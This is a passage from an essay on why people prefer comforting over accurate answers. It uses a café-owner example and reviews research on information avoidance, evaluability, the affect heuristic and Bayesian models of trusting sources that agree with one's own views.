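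Protecting a belief can leave a person less well informed without making her more confident on average. Suppose the café is 60% likely to do well, and the owner will receive accurate news about it. If she accepts the news, she will be certain of success 60% of the time and certain of failure 40% of the time, so her average confidence in success will be 60%. If she instead forgets bad news half the time, she will remember bad news in 20% of cases and no bad news in the other 80%. But if she knows that she tends to forget, remembering no bad news will make her only 75% confident (0.6 / 0.8). Her average confidence will be 0.8 × 75%, which is still 60%.

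She has gained no confidence on average, and in the cases where she forgot bad news she will also make worse decisions. Bénabou and Tirole call this a self-trap. Forgetting would raise her average confidence, to 80%, if she didn't realize she was doing it. It could also benefit her if she preferred steady moderate hope to a mixture of joy and despair, or if the confidence helped her work harder. So when comfort depends on forgetting, people often gain the most from it when they are least aware of what they are doing.

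### What people give up in order not to know

What people would pay to avoid information is easier to observe than what they would pay for a belief. Even so, a person who skips a medical test may only dislike the bill or the waiting room. Golman and colleagues therefore count avoidance as active only if the person knows the information is available and would avoid it even if it were free.

These criteria exclude a lot of behavior that looks like avoidance. In a survey of more than 2,200 people at high risk of HIV, 18% of those who had taken a test never came back for the result. Only 23% of this group, or about 4% of everyone tested, said they stayed away because they were afraid.

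The herpes experiment meets both criteria, because the 5% who avoided one result and the 16% who avoided the more feared one had to give up $10 to do so. *Fantasy and Dread* (Ganguly and Tasoff, 2017) also reports that everyone who refused the less feared result refused the other. Neither virus is curable, but a result could still affect how people act toward their partners. In another experiment, participants could pay to learn the outcome of a lottery early, although they could do nothing with the information. They were more likely to pay when the prize was larger. Belief-based utility explains why people would pay both for useless good news and to avoid useful bad news, which standard theory can't easily do. The amounts are modest, though, and most participants would not give up even $10 to avoid a result.

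#### Huntington's disease

A test result matters much more to people at risk of Huntington's disease. The disease usually begins in middle age, gradually destroys movement and thought, and kills after about 20 years. A child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting it. Since 1993, a blood test has been able to show for certain whether someone will develop it. The laboratory work costs $200 to $300.

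Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (2013), studied 1,001 at-risk people who had not taken the test when they joined. Only about 7% took it over ten years. Interviewed in the American Economic Association's *I don't want to know* (2017), Hagmann recalled that non-economists often see no use in the test because there is no cure. But people who knew they carried the gene were more than twice as likely to retire in a given period as those who knew they did not, and more likely to make major changes to their finances. People who were unsure behaved almost exactly like people who knew they were healthy. For pregnancy, divorce, finances and recreation, this was true even of people whose symptoms implied a risk above 90%.

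Their beliefs about their risk were as optimistic as their plans. Among untested people in whom a clinician saw unmistakable signs of the disease, the average estimate of their own risk was 52%, and 11% saw no risk. The clinicians did not share their assessments, and some people may not have noticed their own symptoms, but Oster and colleagues still found strong optimism after allowing for this.

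To explain these results, they adapted Brunnermeier and Parker's model. In a simple example, a healthy life with the right plans is worth 1, a life with the disease and the right plans is worth 0, and planning for the wrong one subtracts 0.5. Looking forward to a life is worth 0.45 times as much as living it. A woman at 50% risk who stays untested can believe she is healthy and get the full 0.45 from anticipation. If she takes the test, she keeps that pleasure only after a good result, so she loses 0.225 on average. But she also avoids a 50% chance of making the wrong plans, which is worth 0.25. The test is therefore worth only 0.025 to her, and a small fee or an awkward appointment could be enough to put her off. If she got no pleasure from anticipation, the test would be worth 0.25, ten times as much.

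The model also fits the finding that people were more likely to take the test as their symptoms grew, which standard theory has trouble explaining. With the same numbers, a woman at 80% risk loses 0.36 of anticipation and gains 0.4 by planning correctly, so the test is worth 0.04 to her, more than at 50% risk. Without anticipation, she would already be planning for the disease, and the test would be worth 0.1, compared with 0.25 at 50% risk, so testing should become less common as risk rises above 50%. Standard theory can produce the observed pattern only if planning for illness when healthy does much more harm than planning for health when ill.

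Oster and colleagues conclude that people who avoid the test are not making a mistake. This follows from the model's assumption that people hold whatever beliefs make them best off overall. The data show that these people are hopeful and untested, but not that they would defend their hopes if they knew how unlikely those hopes were to come true. Beliefs this far from the truth would also fit the explanation that wishes distort judgment.

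#### Investors who don't look

Investors can check their accounts for free at any time. Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi found that they log in more often on days when the market has risen than when it has fallen, a pattern known as the ostrich effect. Golman and colleagues also describe a larger study by Sicherman and others that followed American retirement savers for two years. Those who avoided looking at losses in 2007 tended to do so in 2008 as well, although the market behaved very differently in the two years. People with more money invested were more likely to avoid looking.

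The weekend logins are the most revealing because markets are closed and balances don't change, so a second look on a Sunday provides no news and can't lead to a trade. Investors were more likely to log in repeatedly on weekends after the market had risen, and this pattern was stronger than during the week. This is hard to explain unless people enjoy looking at good news they already have. Not looking may even save them money if it stops them from selling in a panic.

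### Can a person choose what to believe?

The café owner can decide not to read the email and know exactly why. It is much stranger for the owner to believe the reassurance because it is pleasant. Bennett and Friedman raised this objection to Caplan, saying they could not see what it would mean to hold an opinion without thinking it correct. If voters do think their opinions are correct, they argued, then the voters are simply mistaken and haven't made a choice.

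In *Reply to My Critics*, Caplan (2008) answered that people can hold contradictory beliefs, most of which they aren't thinking about at any moment, and that the consequences of error can affect which one they act on. A believer may be sure in the mosque that death in battle leads to paradise, but think differently on the battlefield. Caplan also argued that some acts fall between deliberate and accidental. A drunk driver does not choose to crash, but he chose to drink knowing the risk, and harsher penalties can make such crashes rarer. Caplan placed people who jump to conclusions, or who refuse to listen to criticism because it upsets them, between those who set out to deceive themselves and those who err by accident.

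This seems right about how people come to hold beliefs, but it weakens the claim that they accept the loss of accuracy. The drunk driver's choices contributed to the crash, but few people would say that he accepted the crash in exchange for drinking. Brunnermeier and Parker describe the process as hardwired and subconscious, and people in their model can't work out the true odds or tell that their beliefs are biased. Bénabou and Tirole also require some "opaqueness", though they cite experiments in which very weak excuses were enough.

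The objection has less force against ratings. The owner can enjoy the reassurance, thank the adviser and give him five stars while thinking that he is probably wrong. She would be trading accuracy for comfort without deceiving herself. The same goes for choosing which adviser to ask.

### Do people know the price?

There is evidence that people who give up accuracy for comfort misjudge both what they lose and what they gain. Golman and colleagues report that knowing the worst often causes less anxiety than suspecting it. They describe a study by Smith and others of patients whose bowel surgery had left them with an external pouch. For some the change was permanent, while others might later have it reversed. The patients who might have a reversal were slightly happier at first. Over six months, however, they grew more and more miserable, while those with no hope of a reversal adapted until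 they were as happy as the general population. The study did not look at people who avoided information, but it suggests that staying uncertain can be a poor way to find comfort.

Choosing comfort over accuracy can also do great harm. Women whose breast cancer symptoms are getting worse wait longer to see a doctor than women whose symptoms are stable or fading, although they have the most to lose by waiting. It is hard to believe that many of them would think the comfort was worth the risk. Because the comfort is immediate and the harm comes months later, a woman who had planned to see a doctor promptly might still put it off when the time came.

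Defenders of this view can reply that people don't need to calculate the trade-off, as long as their behavior responds to what they stand to lose. Some behavior does respond this way. In work by Ferrer and others, people who expected bad news to devastate them were less willing to learn their risk of a disease, unless they believed they could do something about it. But people can respond to a loss without judging its size correctly, just as a shopper who always thinks the price is half what it is will still buy less when it rises.

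### When other people pay

The case for comfort is strongest when the person who enjoys it also bears the consequences. Someone who avoids learning a herpes test result keeps their peace of mind, but their partner bears part of the risk. According to Pacific Standard's *You Probably Have Herpes, so Stop Laughing About It*, people who know they have the virus and tell their partner can halve the risk of passing it on.

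Voting is the extreme case. If ten million people each avoid a tenth of a cent's worth of hard thinking and the tariff passes, each of them loses $10,000. Caplan accepts this consequence. He holds that consuming irrationality can be efficient but usually won't be when private and social costs differ. In *The Logic of Collective Belief*, he compares rational voting to a collective good that no individual has much reason to supply.

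Denial can also spread. Suppose the owner has a business partner who keeps spending as if the café were thriving. If the café is failing, the partner's spending adds to her losses, which makes the truth more painful and gives her more reason to avoid it. If she keeps spending too, she has the same effect on her partner. Bénabou and Tirole call this "Mutually Assured Delusion" and suspect it contributed to the two space shuttle disasters and the 2008 financial crisis. When one person's blind persistence helps the others, as it can in a team working for a good cause, the truth becomes easier for them to bear, so they have less reason to deny it.

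Comfort is a real benefit, but trading accuracy for it can be good for the owner and bad overall. Her satisfaction with the trade therefore does not settle whether anyone should help her keep it. The benefit still has to be weighed, as Golman stressed in the American Economic Association's interview, because making people face information they don't want also makes them suffer.

### What the owner would do

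If the owner is trading accuracy for comfort, she should give up less accuracy when she has more money at stake. Suppose the reassurance is worth $3,000 to her. With $50,000 at stake, 20 percentage points of accuracy are worth $10,000, so she should heed the warning. If the landlord lets her leave the lease early and she can lose only $5,000, the same 20 points are worth $1,000, so she should accept the reassurance.

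Testing this prediction requires care, because whatever makes errors more serious often makes the truth more frightening too. People avoided the result for the more feared virus more often, and investors with more money were more likely to avoid looking at losses. Both findings appear to contradict the prediction, but the comfort at stake had grown along with the consequences of being wrong. Medical treatments raise a similar problem. In a study by Yaniv and others, between 33% and 47% of people said they would want a genetic test for an untreatable condition, and between 80% and 93% wanted it when a treatment existed. A treatment makes ignorance more harmful, but it also makes bad news less frightening. A clean test has to make mistakes more serious without changing the comfort at stake, for example by paying people for correct answers.

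The view also predicts that the owner will stand by her choice if we show her the 60% and the 80% and explain what she could lose because of the difference. She should say that she knew, or that she doesn't mind, and follow the reassurance anyway, whereas an owner misled by her hopes would switch.

This is a fair test of someone who knowingly gives a high rating to a pleasant answer or leaves an email unread. It is less fair to the people in Brunnermeier and Parker's model, because telling them the odds destroys the belief they were enjoying. They might change their plans and still wish that nobody had told them. A better test for them would be to ask in advance whether they want an adviser who will correct them when they are too hopeful. People who are content to trade accuracy for comfort should turn that adviser down, even if the advice is free.

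## The view that people do not notice the conflict

The café owner may follow the reassurance because she never notices that the pleasant answer is the less accurate one. She would then be blind to the trade-off in the strict sense, without wanting to be deceived or deciding that comfort is worth the risk. She can feel how pleasant an answer is as soon as she hears it, but she can't tell from hearing it how likely it is to be true. If both answers seem about equally reliable to her, she sees no trade-off and takes the more pleasant one.

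The explanation does not require her to have any hopes for the café, so it should apply equally to people choosing something they hardly care about, such as a used book.

### The torn dictionary

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine they were music majors shopping for a second-hand music dictionary, with $10 to $50 to spend. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students saw both and named a price for each (joint evaluation). Others saw only one and did not know the other existed (separate evaluation).

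Students who saw both dictionaries offered more for the bigger one, but students who saw only one offered more if it was the smaller. Hsee attributes this to a difference in evaluability between the two features. Anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad, but few students know whether 20,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, so the number had little effect on their offers until they saw it next to 10,000. They presumably cared about entries all along, since they offered more for them once they could compare the numbers.

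The gap between the two groups who saw a single dictionary could be due to chance (p = 0.1), although the reversal as a whole is much more secure. Hsee found a clearer gap when 112 students named salaries for programmers who would work in a computer language called KY. One candidate had better grades, on the five-point scale of the students' own university, and the other had written more KY programs. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, report the average salaries:

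| Option | Average offer, seen alone | Average offer, seen together |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary with 10,000 entries, like new | $24 | $19 |
| Dictionary with 20,000 entries, torn cover | $20 | $27 |
| Programmer with 10 KY programs, grade average 4.9 | $32,700 | $31,200 |
| Programmer with 70 KY programs, grade average 3.0 | $26,800 | $33,200 |

Hsee also asked the students who saw only one candidate to rate, from 1 to 4, how clear an idea they had of what each figure meant. Their ratings averaged 3.7 for grades and 2.1 for the number of programs. With these ratings, Hsee could measure evaluability directly instead of inferring it from the choices it is supposed to explain.

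An earlier experiment described by Hsee and colleagues comes closer to the conflict between accuracy and comfort. Participants imagined settling a dispute with a neighbor. They could receive $600 while the neighbor got $800, or both could get $500. When participants compared the two settlements, 75% found the unequal one more acceptable. When they judged the settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal split more acceptable. People can easily feel slighted when a neighbor gets more, even if they have trouble judging whether $600 is a good settlement.

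A person needs background knowledge to judge a figure on its own. Hsee and colleagues illustrate this with two business school applicants who scored 610 and 590 on an admissions test. Someone who knows only that higher is better will form about the same impression of both. If they learn that the average is 600, one score looks good and the other bad. If the average is 500, both look almost equally good. Similarly, the café owner could learn that her second adviser is right 80% of the time and still not know whether that is impressive for someone who advises on commercial rents.

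In an experiment by Hsee (1998), people who saw two sets of dinnerware separately judged 24 intact pieces more favorably than a set with the same 24 pieces, seven more intact ones and a few broken ones. The ranking reversed when people saw the sets together. The students who saw a single dictionary could simply have liked tidy books, but hardly anyone would defend preferring the smaller dinnerware set, because the larger one contains everything in it.

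### Answering an easier question

Kahneman and Frederick (2002), in *Representativeness Revisited*, proposed that people who can't judge an attribute often answer an easier question instead, usually without noticing. They called this attribute substitution. The owner's hard question is "is this right?" If she answers the easier question, "does this feel right?", she will sincerely believe that she has answered the hard one.

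An answer can feel right because it takes little effort. *Side effects may include* (Rodriguez and Oppenheimer, 2025) describes an experiment in which Schwarz and others asked people to recall either six or twelve occasions when they had been assertive. Those who recalled six generally rated themselves as more assertive, despite having half as much evidence, because six examples were easier to recall. The owner might likewise find a one-line verdict more convincing than a spreadsheet because it is easier to follow.

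An answer can also feel right because a person likes it. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) tried to explain why people who think a technology like pesticides or X-rays is useful usually also think it is safe. Risk and benefit are separate matters, and if anything they should rise together, since societies tend to ban whatever is both dangerous and useless. The researchers proposed that people judge both from their overall feeling about the technology, a shortcut called the affect heuristic.

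In a test of this, students read a short text about the good safety record of nuclear power. On a ten-point scale, their average rating of the risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61, and their rating of the benefits rose from 5.25 to 6.02. The text did not discuss the benefits, but the students now liked nuclear power better.

Many people did not respond this way. Across all the texts and technologies, the information changed the rating it was meant to change only half the time. In those cases, the other rating changed as predicted 45% of the time and in the opposite direction 23% of the time. The overall pattern still seems reliable, because *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* reports two larger studies that replicated it.

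People appear to rely on the shortcut more when they are hurried. In another experiment by Finucane and colleagues, 54 students rated 23 technologies and activities, and some of them had only about five seconds for each rating. The correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit averaged -0.37 among the hurried students and -0.12 among the rest. For alcoholic drinks, the correlations were -0.71 and 0.07, respectively. With more time, people could apparently see drinking as both pleasant and dangerous.

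In studies of motivated reasoning, too, liking something raises a person's opinion of its other qualities. But the students had nothing to gain from nuclear power being useful. If a feeling can shift judgment even when a person has nothing to gain, the owner could overrate the reassurance without any wish to protect her plans.

### When every reason points the same way

People also miss a conflict when they have come to believe that every reason favors the same choice. The political scientist Robert Jervis called this "belief overkill." He noticed that supporters of a nuclear test ban thought testing was a serious health danger, would not greatly improve weapons, and caused international tension. Opponents usually disagreed on all three points, although the health effects of fallout have nothing to do with the military value of testing.

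In *Belief-Overkill in Political Judgments*, Baron (2009) tested whether people drawn to a candidate by a moral issue would also start to count the candidate's position on another issue as a strength. In the study, 171 people each judged 36 pairs of invented candidates. Every pair differed on one moral issue, such as a constitutional ban on same-sex marriage, and one other issue, such as higher taxes on the rich. One candidate was conservative on the first and liberal on the second, and the other candidate was the reverse. Participants said whom they preferred, and then which candidate each issue favored.

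This happened, but the effect was small. On a five-point scale, each extra point of feeling about the moral issue moved the judgment of the other issue by about 0.09 points. The effect in the opposite direction was about 0.01 points. In fewer than 6% of judgments, participants reversed the view of a policy they had taken with other candidates, but when they strongly favored a candidate, 83% of these reversals went in that candidate's favor.

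Participants reported that the two issues pulled in different directions in only a third of the pairs. This probably overstates how often people miss a conflict. The pairs would divide a loyal Democrat or Republican, but a voter who opposes same-sex marriage and wants to tax the rich has no conflict to notice. A quarter of participants saw a conflict in 7% of the pairs or fewer, and another quarter saw one in 56% or more.

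Baron regards belief overkill as a form of self-deception, although his experiment could not distinguish between the possible mechanisms. If he is right, it involves a wish for a decision with no arguments against it. An owner who has half decided to take the premises might then come to believe that the street is lively, the rent is fair and the second adviser is out of touch, and so see no sacrifice in ignoring the warning.

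### Why people avoid weighing values

Fiske and Tetlock (1997), in *Taboo Trade-offs*, explain the difficulty, stress and awkwardness mentioned in *Coping With Trade-Offs*. Trade-offs are hard because people often have neither the experience nor a cultural standard for deciding how much of one value to give up for another. They are unpleasant because some comparisons seem to damage the thing compared. Someone who calculates what a friendship is worth in dollars, for example, may feel like a bad friend.

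Trade-offs that put a price on sacred values are awkward because other people are watching. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) reports experiments in which people responded to such trade-offs with moral outrage. Politicians and officials who have to make them therefore tend to hide them behind vague appeals to shared values, or leave them to little-known committees.

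Usually nobody needs to hide the conflict, because custom has already settled what to do. Fiske and Tetlock give the example of farming among the Moose people of West Africa. Those in authority decide when to plant and which field to work each day, and the villagers share responsibility for the labor. The villagers could organize either part differently, but they rarely see a choice. Similarly, if the café owner's friends always encourage one another's plans, it may not occur to her that encouragement and frankness are alternatives.

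People start to notice such choices when something disturbs the routine, for example a new technology, a new institution or contact with people who do things differently. Tetlock also expects people to weigh a choice more carefully when both values are important and neither clearly matters more. Having to justify oneself can help too, depending on the audience. A model by Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger predicts that people think flexibly, and criticize their own position in advance, when they don't know what the audience believes and have not yet committed themselves. It also predicts that people who know the audience's views shift toward them, and that people who have already taken a position spend most of their effort defending it. The owner would therefore do better to explain her plan before she signs the lease, and to a bank manager she has never met rather than an enthusiastic cousin.

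In this account, only the people who follow custom may be blind to the trade-off. Those who avoid it because it is painful must already have been at least partly aware of it.

### Consequences nobody asked about

People can overlook a conflict even when they know enough to see it. Rodriguez and Oppenheimer, both at Carnegie Mellon University, asked participants to rate plans such as paying teachers a bonus for their students' test scores. Participants then listed two good and two bad consequences of each plan and rated it again. Their ratings fell by an average of 0.2 points on a five-point scale. They had come up with the bad consequences themselves, such as "teachers teach to the test", so they could have taken them into account the first time. Rodriguez and Oppenheimer call this consequence neglect. People judge a plan by how well it solves the immediate problem and don't consider its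 other effects.

In a further study with 270 people, ratings fell by 0.21 points after participants listed consequences, by 0.01 after they thought about how to carry out the plan, and by 0.04 when they just rated it twice. More thought made little difference unless it was about consequences. People were no better at judging their own plans, and those who scored well on a test of reflective thinking showed about as much neglect as everyone else.

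The effect is small and uneven, though. Sheedy (2025), in *The Consequences People Don’t See Coming (But Probably Should)*, describes participants who realized that if a college banned alcohol, more students might drive off campus to drink. But ratings of plans to control campus drinking fell clearly in only one of the three studies that included them. Participants also had nothing at stake, and Rodriguez and Oppenheimer accept that people may be more thorough when they have something at stake. Participants may also have overlooked both good and bad consequences, then given more weight to the bad ones once they thought of them.

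If the café owner starts by asking whether the street has enough customers, the reassurance fully answers her question. The question leaves out the rent, so she may not consider that a busy café can still go bankrupt.

### What a number adds

Numbers can make one side of a conflict much easier to see than the other. *Does counting change what counts? (2024)* reports 21 experiments in which more than 23,000 participants made choices such as whether to pick an employee more likely to advance or one more likely to stay. Participants saw one of the two qualities, chosen at random, as a number and the other in words or as a picture. They shifted toward whichever option was better on the quality shown as a number. The researchers call this quantification fixation, and also found it in hiring tasks with real money and in donations to charity.

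Because the format was random, the importance of the qualities can't explain the shift. The shift appears to happen partly because numbers are easier to compare than words or pictures.

This does not always favor accuracy. Suppose the first adviser tells the owner that 2,000 people walk past the premises every day, and the second says the rent is "awfully high for a café". The second adviser may understand the business far better, but the owner will find the first adviser's figure easier to use. To weigh the rent as easily as the foot traffic, she would need to know it as a share of likely sales.

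### How much of the gap she has to see

In the rating formula, blindness means that comfort counts in full but the difference in accuracy counts only in part. With a = 20, the owner heeds the warning only if she detects more than three-quarters of the gap between 60% and 80%. If she cared twice as much about accuracy (a = 40), she would need to detect only more than three-eighths of it.

Seeing both answers together does not show the owner which adviser is more likely to be right. The students with two dictionaries could compare the number of entries, and they knew that more was better. The owner has two confident sentences and no comparable measure of their accuracy. She can see only that the advisers disagree about the café and that one answer is nicer. To judge who is more likely to be right, she would need to know how they reached their conclusions or how often they had been right before.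 Otherwise she has to wait for the café's accounts, and any rating she gives an adviser in the meantime will depend mostly on how the answer made her feel at the time.

### Do people really miss the conflict?

The main objection is that people often see these conflicts clearly and suffer because of them. Fiske and Tetlock describe an experiment in which Tetlock and Boettger had participants act as regulators deciding on a blood clot drug. The drug would save 300, 600 or 900 lives, but in some versions its side effects would also kill 100 or 300 people. When participants were publicly accountable for allowing a drug with fatal side effects onto the market, many wanted to delay the decision for a year, the longest time allowed, even though the experimenters had told them that a safer drug had almost no chance of appearing by then. They were also eager to pass the decision to another agency.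 Participants would have had no reason to delay the decision or pass it on if they had not noticed the conflict.

Defenders of the view can reply that the experimenters pointed out the conflict to the participants, who read the numbers of deaths and lives saved together. The experiment shows that people feel a conflict once someone lays it out, which this view also predicts, but not how often they would notice one unaided.

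The reply is reasonable, but it limits the view to cases where accuracy has no visible sign. People who pay $10 to avoid a herpes result know that they are giving up information. The café owner is a less clear case. She has heard the warning, so she almost certainly knows that the news might be bad, but she may not notice that the adviser she prefers is the one less likely to be right.

### Making accuracy visible

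If the owner has not noticed the difference in accuracy, showing it to her should change her choice without changing her values. Suppose she says how much accuracy matters to her, and then sees that answers like the reassurance have been right 60 times out of 100 and answers like the warning 80 times. She should switch to the warning, perhaps with some surprise, and say that accuracy matters to her as much as before.

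An owner misled by her hopes might also switch, but we would expect her to look for faults in the record first. We could better distinguish her from someone who hadn't noticed the conflict by asking both to advise a stranger who has received the same two answers. The hopeful owner should do better than she did for herself, because she has no hopes of her own to protect. The other person should find it just as hard as before to tell which answer is more accurate.

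The way researchers display accuracy could distort the test. If they label the two answers 60% and 80% but give no number for comfort, quantification fixation could lead the owner to give accuracy more weight than she thinks it deserves. Her switch would then be partly due to the format. Researchers could check this by showing some people the record in words or as a picture, and by adding a numerical rating of how pleasant other listeners found each answer.

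Comparing options side by side has a similar drawback. Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, point out that people often choose this way but then live with only one option, so a difference that looked important during the choice may hardly matter afterwards. The evidence is mixed. *Distinction Bias*, an entry in FORRT's atlas of replications, lists one attempt, by Anvari and others. People who compared outcomes side by side overestimated how much happier they would be to sell 160 books than 80, but they did not exaggerate differences in kind in the same way.

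If this bias affects the owner, it should mislead her more about comfort than about accuracy. A gentle tone may seem important when she compares it with a blunt one, but matter little to her a week later, when she has only one answer in mind. But if the rent is too high, she will lose the same amount of money whether or not she compared the answers.

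## The view that trusting agreement is reasonable inference

The café owner has no track record for either adviser, but she has spent months on the street, counting passers-by and watching the other cafés. If an adviser reaches the same conclusion as she did without knowing hers, that is some evidence that he understands the business. On this view, she uses agreement as one of her few clues to an adviser's accuracy. She is estimating accuracy as well as she can, rather than overlooking it or giving it up for comfort.

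Skeptics of motivated reasoning argue that dismissing unwelcome evidence can also be reasonable inference. Someone who rejects a study may dislike its conclusion but also have good reason to think it is false, and false conclusions come from bad studies more often than from good ones. *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation*, a review, argues that research on divided opinion about the climate fits this account as well as it fits motivated reasoning. People may all want accurate beliefs but disagree about which evidence is credible.

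### What one agreement is worth

Suppose the owner is right about 70% of yes-or-no questions on running a café. An adviser is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or poor (right 60% of the time), and his mistakes are unrelated to hers. She and a good adviser agree when both are right (0.7 × 0.9 = 63% of the time) or both are wrong (0.3 × 0.1 = 3% of the time), so they agree 66% of the time. She and a poor adviser agree 42% + 12% = 54% of the time.

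Since good advisers agree with her more often, one agreement should raise her estimate that this adviser is good from 50% to 66 / (66 + 54), or 55%. Good advisers disagree with her 34% of the time and poor ones 46%, so one disagreement should lower her estimate to 34 / (34 + 46), or 42.5%. Ten agreements in a row would raise it to 88%. Each agreement would raise her estimate more if she knew more. If she were right 90% of the time, a single agreement would raise it from 50% to 59%.

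She should still take account of an adviser who disagrees with her. On average, an adviser of unknown quality is right 75% of the time, which is more often than she is. If he contradicts an answer she is 70% sure of, the chance that she is right and he is wrong is proportional to 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.175, and the chance of the reverse is proportional to 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.225. Her confidence should fall to 44%, so she should change her mind even though she should also think less of the adviser. It can therefore be reasonable to learn from an unwelcome study and still give it a lower rating, as Guess and Coppock's participants did.

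### When she knows less than she thinks

Now suppose the owner is really right only half the time but still believes she is right 70% of the time. She agrees with a good adviser 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50% of the time, and with a poor one just as often. Agreement therefore tells her nothing about the adviser's quality, and her confidence that he is good should stay at 50% whatever he says. But she makes the same calculation as before, so her confidence still rises to 55% when he agrees and falls to 42.5% when he doesn't.

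The error does not cancel out, because each disagreement lowers her estimate of an adviser more than each agreement raises it. After ten of each, she puts the chance that an honest adviser is good at 27%, whether he is good or poor. An adviser who just repeats her opinions reaches 88% after ten questions. She never wanted flattery and has followed Bayes' rule throughout, but her one mistake, which was about herself, leads her to prefer the flatterer.

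### Why bad news makes a source look worse

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, work out what news outlets do when readers judge them this way. They give the example of a newspaper reporting that scientists have achieved cold fusion. A reader who thinks this very unlikely will reasonably conclude that the newspaper has poor information or poor judgment.

In their model, a high-quality outlet always knows the truth and reports it, while an ordinary one is sometimes mistaken. To apply this to advisers, suppose that experts are always right, ordinary advisers are right 80% of the time, and the owner is 70% sure that the street has enough customers. She expects an expert to bring bad news 30% of the time. She expects an honest ordinary adviser to bring it 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 38% of the time, because some of his bad news will be wrong. If she starts out thinking that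 an adviser is equally likely to be either, bad news lowers her estimate of the chance that he is an expert from 50% to 30 / 68, or 44%. If she had been 95% sure about the street, her estimate would fall to 18%.

An ordinary adviser who wants to keep her as a client therefore has a reason to withhold bad news. If she will never learn the truth, his best policy in the model is to give good news as often as an expert would, which means replacing about 21% of his bad news with good news. When the street has too few customers, he will warn her 63% of the time instead of 80%. An owner who understood this would stop treating agreement as a sign of quality, since experts and ordinary advisers would agree with her equally often.

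The reader is worse informed as a result, although she wanted only the truth. Gentzkow and Shapiro therefore caution against taking slanted news as proof that readers like slant. In their model, the slant shrinks as readers become more likely to find out what happened, and it disappears once that likelihood is high enough. They note that local sports columnists, whose predictions the next game will test, do not excessively favor the home team.

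The argument applies to questions with two possible answers and can reverse when the answer is a quantity, as Cheng and Reshidi (2026) explain in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*. Suppose the owner and her advisers all initially expect 1,000 passers-by a day. An adviser with little information has little reason to depart from that figure, so his honest estimates stay close to it. A well-informed adviser will more often say 400 or 1,900. An estimate far from 1,000 is then a sign of knowledge, so a source that wants to look reliable has reason to exaggerate, unless people check surprising answers much more often than expected ones. Whether agreement is good evidence therefore depends on the kind of question, which people may not consider.

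### How a slight bias becomes a large difference in trust

An owner who is right only half the time is an extreme case, but *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, 2024) shows that a much smaller flaw can do as much damage. People in its model follow the news on a series of political questions and never learn the true answers. They judge each source by how well its reports match their own reasoning, which they know is unreliable but believe is free of political bias.

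The model measures accuracy as a correlation with the truth, and bias as a correlation with one side's position once the truth is accounted for. In the long run, a person's trust in a source settles at:

trust = source's accuracy + (own bias × source's bias) / own accuracy

Someone with no bias of their own ends up trusting every source exactly as much as it deserves. Now take a reader with a slight conservative bias of 0.1, and three sources she could follow:

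| Source | True accuracy | Bias | Her trust, if her own accuracy is 0.5 | Her trust, if her own accuracy is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Conservative | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Liberal | 0.4 | -0.5 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

When her reasoning has an accuracy of 0.5, she trusts the conservative source somewhat too much but still prefers the neutral one. At 0.2, she prefers the conservative source, although it is less accurate and her own bias has not changed. Even a perfect source would then have a correlation of only 0.2 with her reasoning, so she has to judge sources by very small differences. The neutral source's correlation is 0.12 and the conservative one's is 0.13. She divides both by 0.2 to estimate how accurate the sources are, and the difference of 0.01 is enough to make her trust the conservative source more.

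In the model, more varied news can reduce this distortion, but it can also leave her trust unchanged or make the distortion worse, because she judges every new source by the same faulty standard. She may also become overconfident. If her conclusions match several sources more closely than a weak but unbiased reasoner's could, she will conclude that she is a better judge than she thought.

The result depends on her certainty that she is unbiased, or very nearly so. That is a strong assumption, but people do seem to see bias mainly in the other side. In *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*, Ditto, Liu and colleagues (2018) asked 951 visitors to a website how well "biased" described the average Democrat and the average Republican. Each party's supporters thought the word fitted the other party much better. Gentzkow and colleagues also point out that without some standard they trust, people could never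 learn which sources are reliable.

The model does not specify where the initial bias comes from. It could come from chance experience, such as having gone to a good public school, or from a wish. The experiments with IQ tests suggest that wishes have only small direct effects on how people weigh clear evidence, but those effects could still grow into large differences in whom people trust. Nobody has measured what share of actual distrust arises this way.

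### The dispute over partisan bias

The debate over whether people judge evidence by their wishes or by their earlier beliefs has been most active in research on politics. Ditto and colleagues pooled 51 experiments with 18,815 American participants. In each, people on the left and right rated nearly identical information that either suited or challenged their politics. Some experimenters changed the result of a study, as Lord, Ross and Lepper did with the death penalty. Others changed the source, as Cohen (2003) did by attributing the same welfare policy to Democrats for some participants and to Republicans for others.

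The average correlation between how well information suited people's politics and how favorably they rated it was 0.245, equivalent to a difference of about half a standard deviation. It was 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives, a gap too small to show that either side was more biased. Correlations in individual studies ranged from almost zero to 0.70. The average was 0.27 in published studies and 0.14 in unpublished ones, so the published literature may overstate the effect.

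Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, object to both designs. Switching the result or the source changes more than what participants want to be true, so the difference in ratings cannot show that wanting caused it. Prior belief is an obvious alternative explanation, as Kunda had already accepted for the death penalty study. Baron, who ran the study of belief overkill, and Jost made the same objection to the meta-analysis, arguing that it is perfectly rational to evaluate new information in light of what one already believes.

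In *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents*, Ditto (2019) replied that this confuses two steps of Bayes' rule. Under the rule, a person multiplies their prior odds by a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the new evidence favors one hypothesis over another. Prior beliefs belong in the prior odds. If people also use them to set the likelihood ratio, they discount evidence just because it contradicts what they believe, and in the extreme case no evidence could correct a mistake. The meta-analysis therefore excluded studies that measured only what people concluded and kept those that asked them to judge the information itself.

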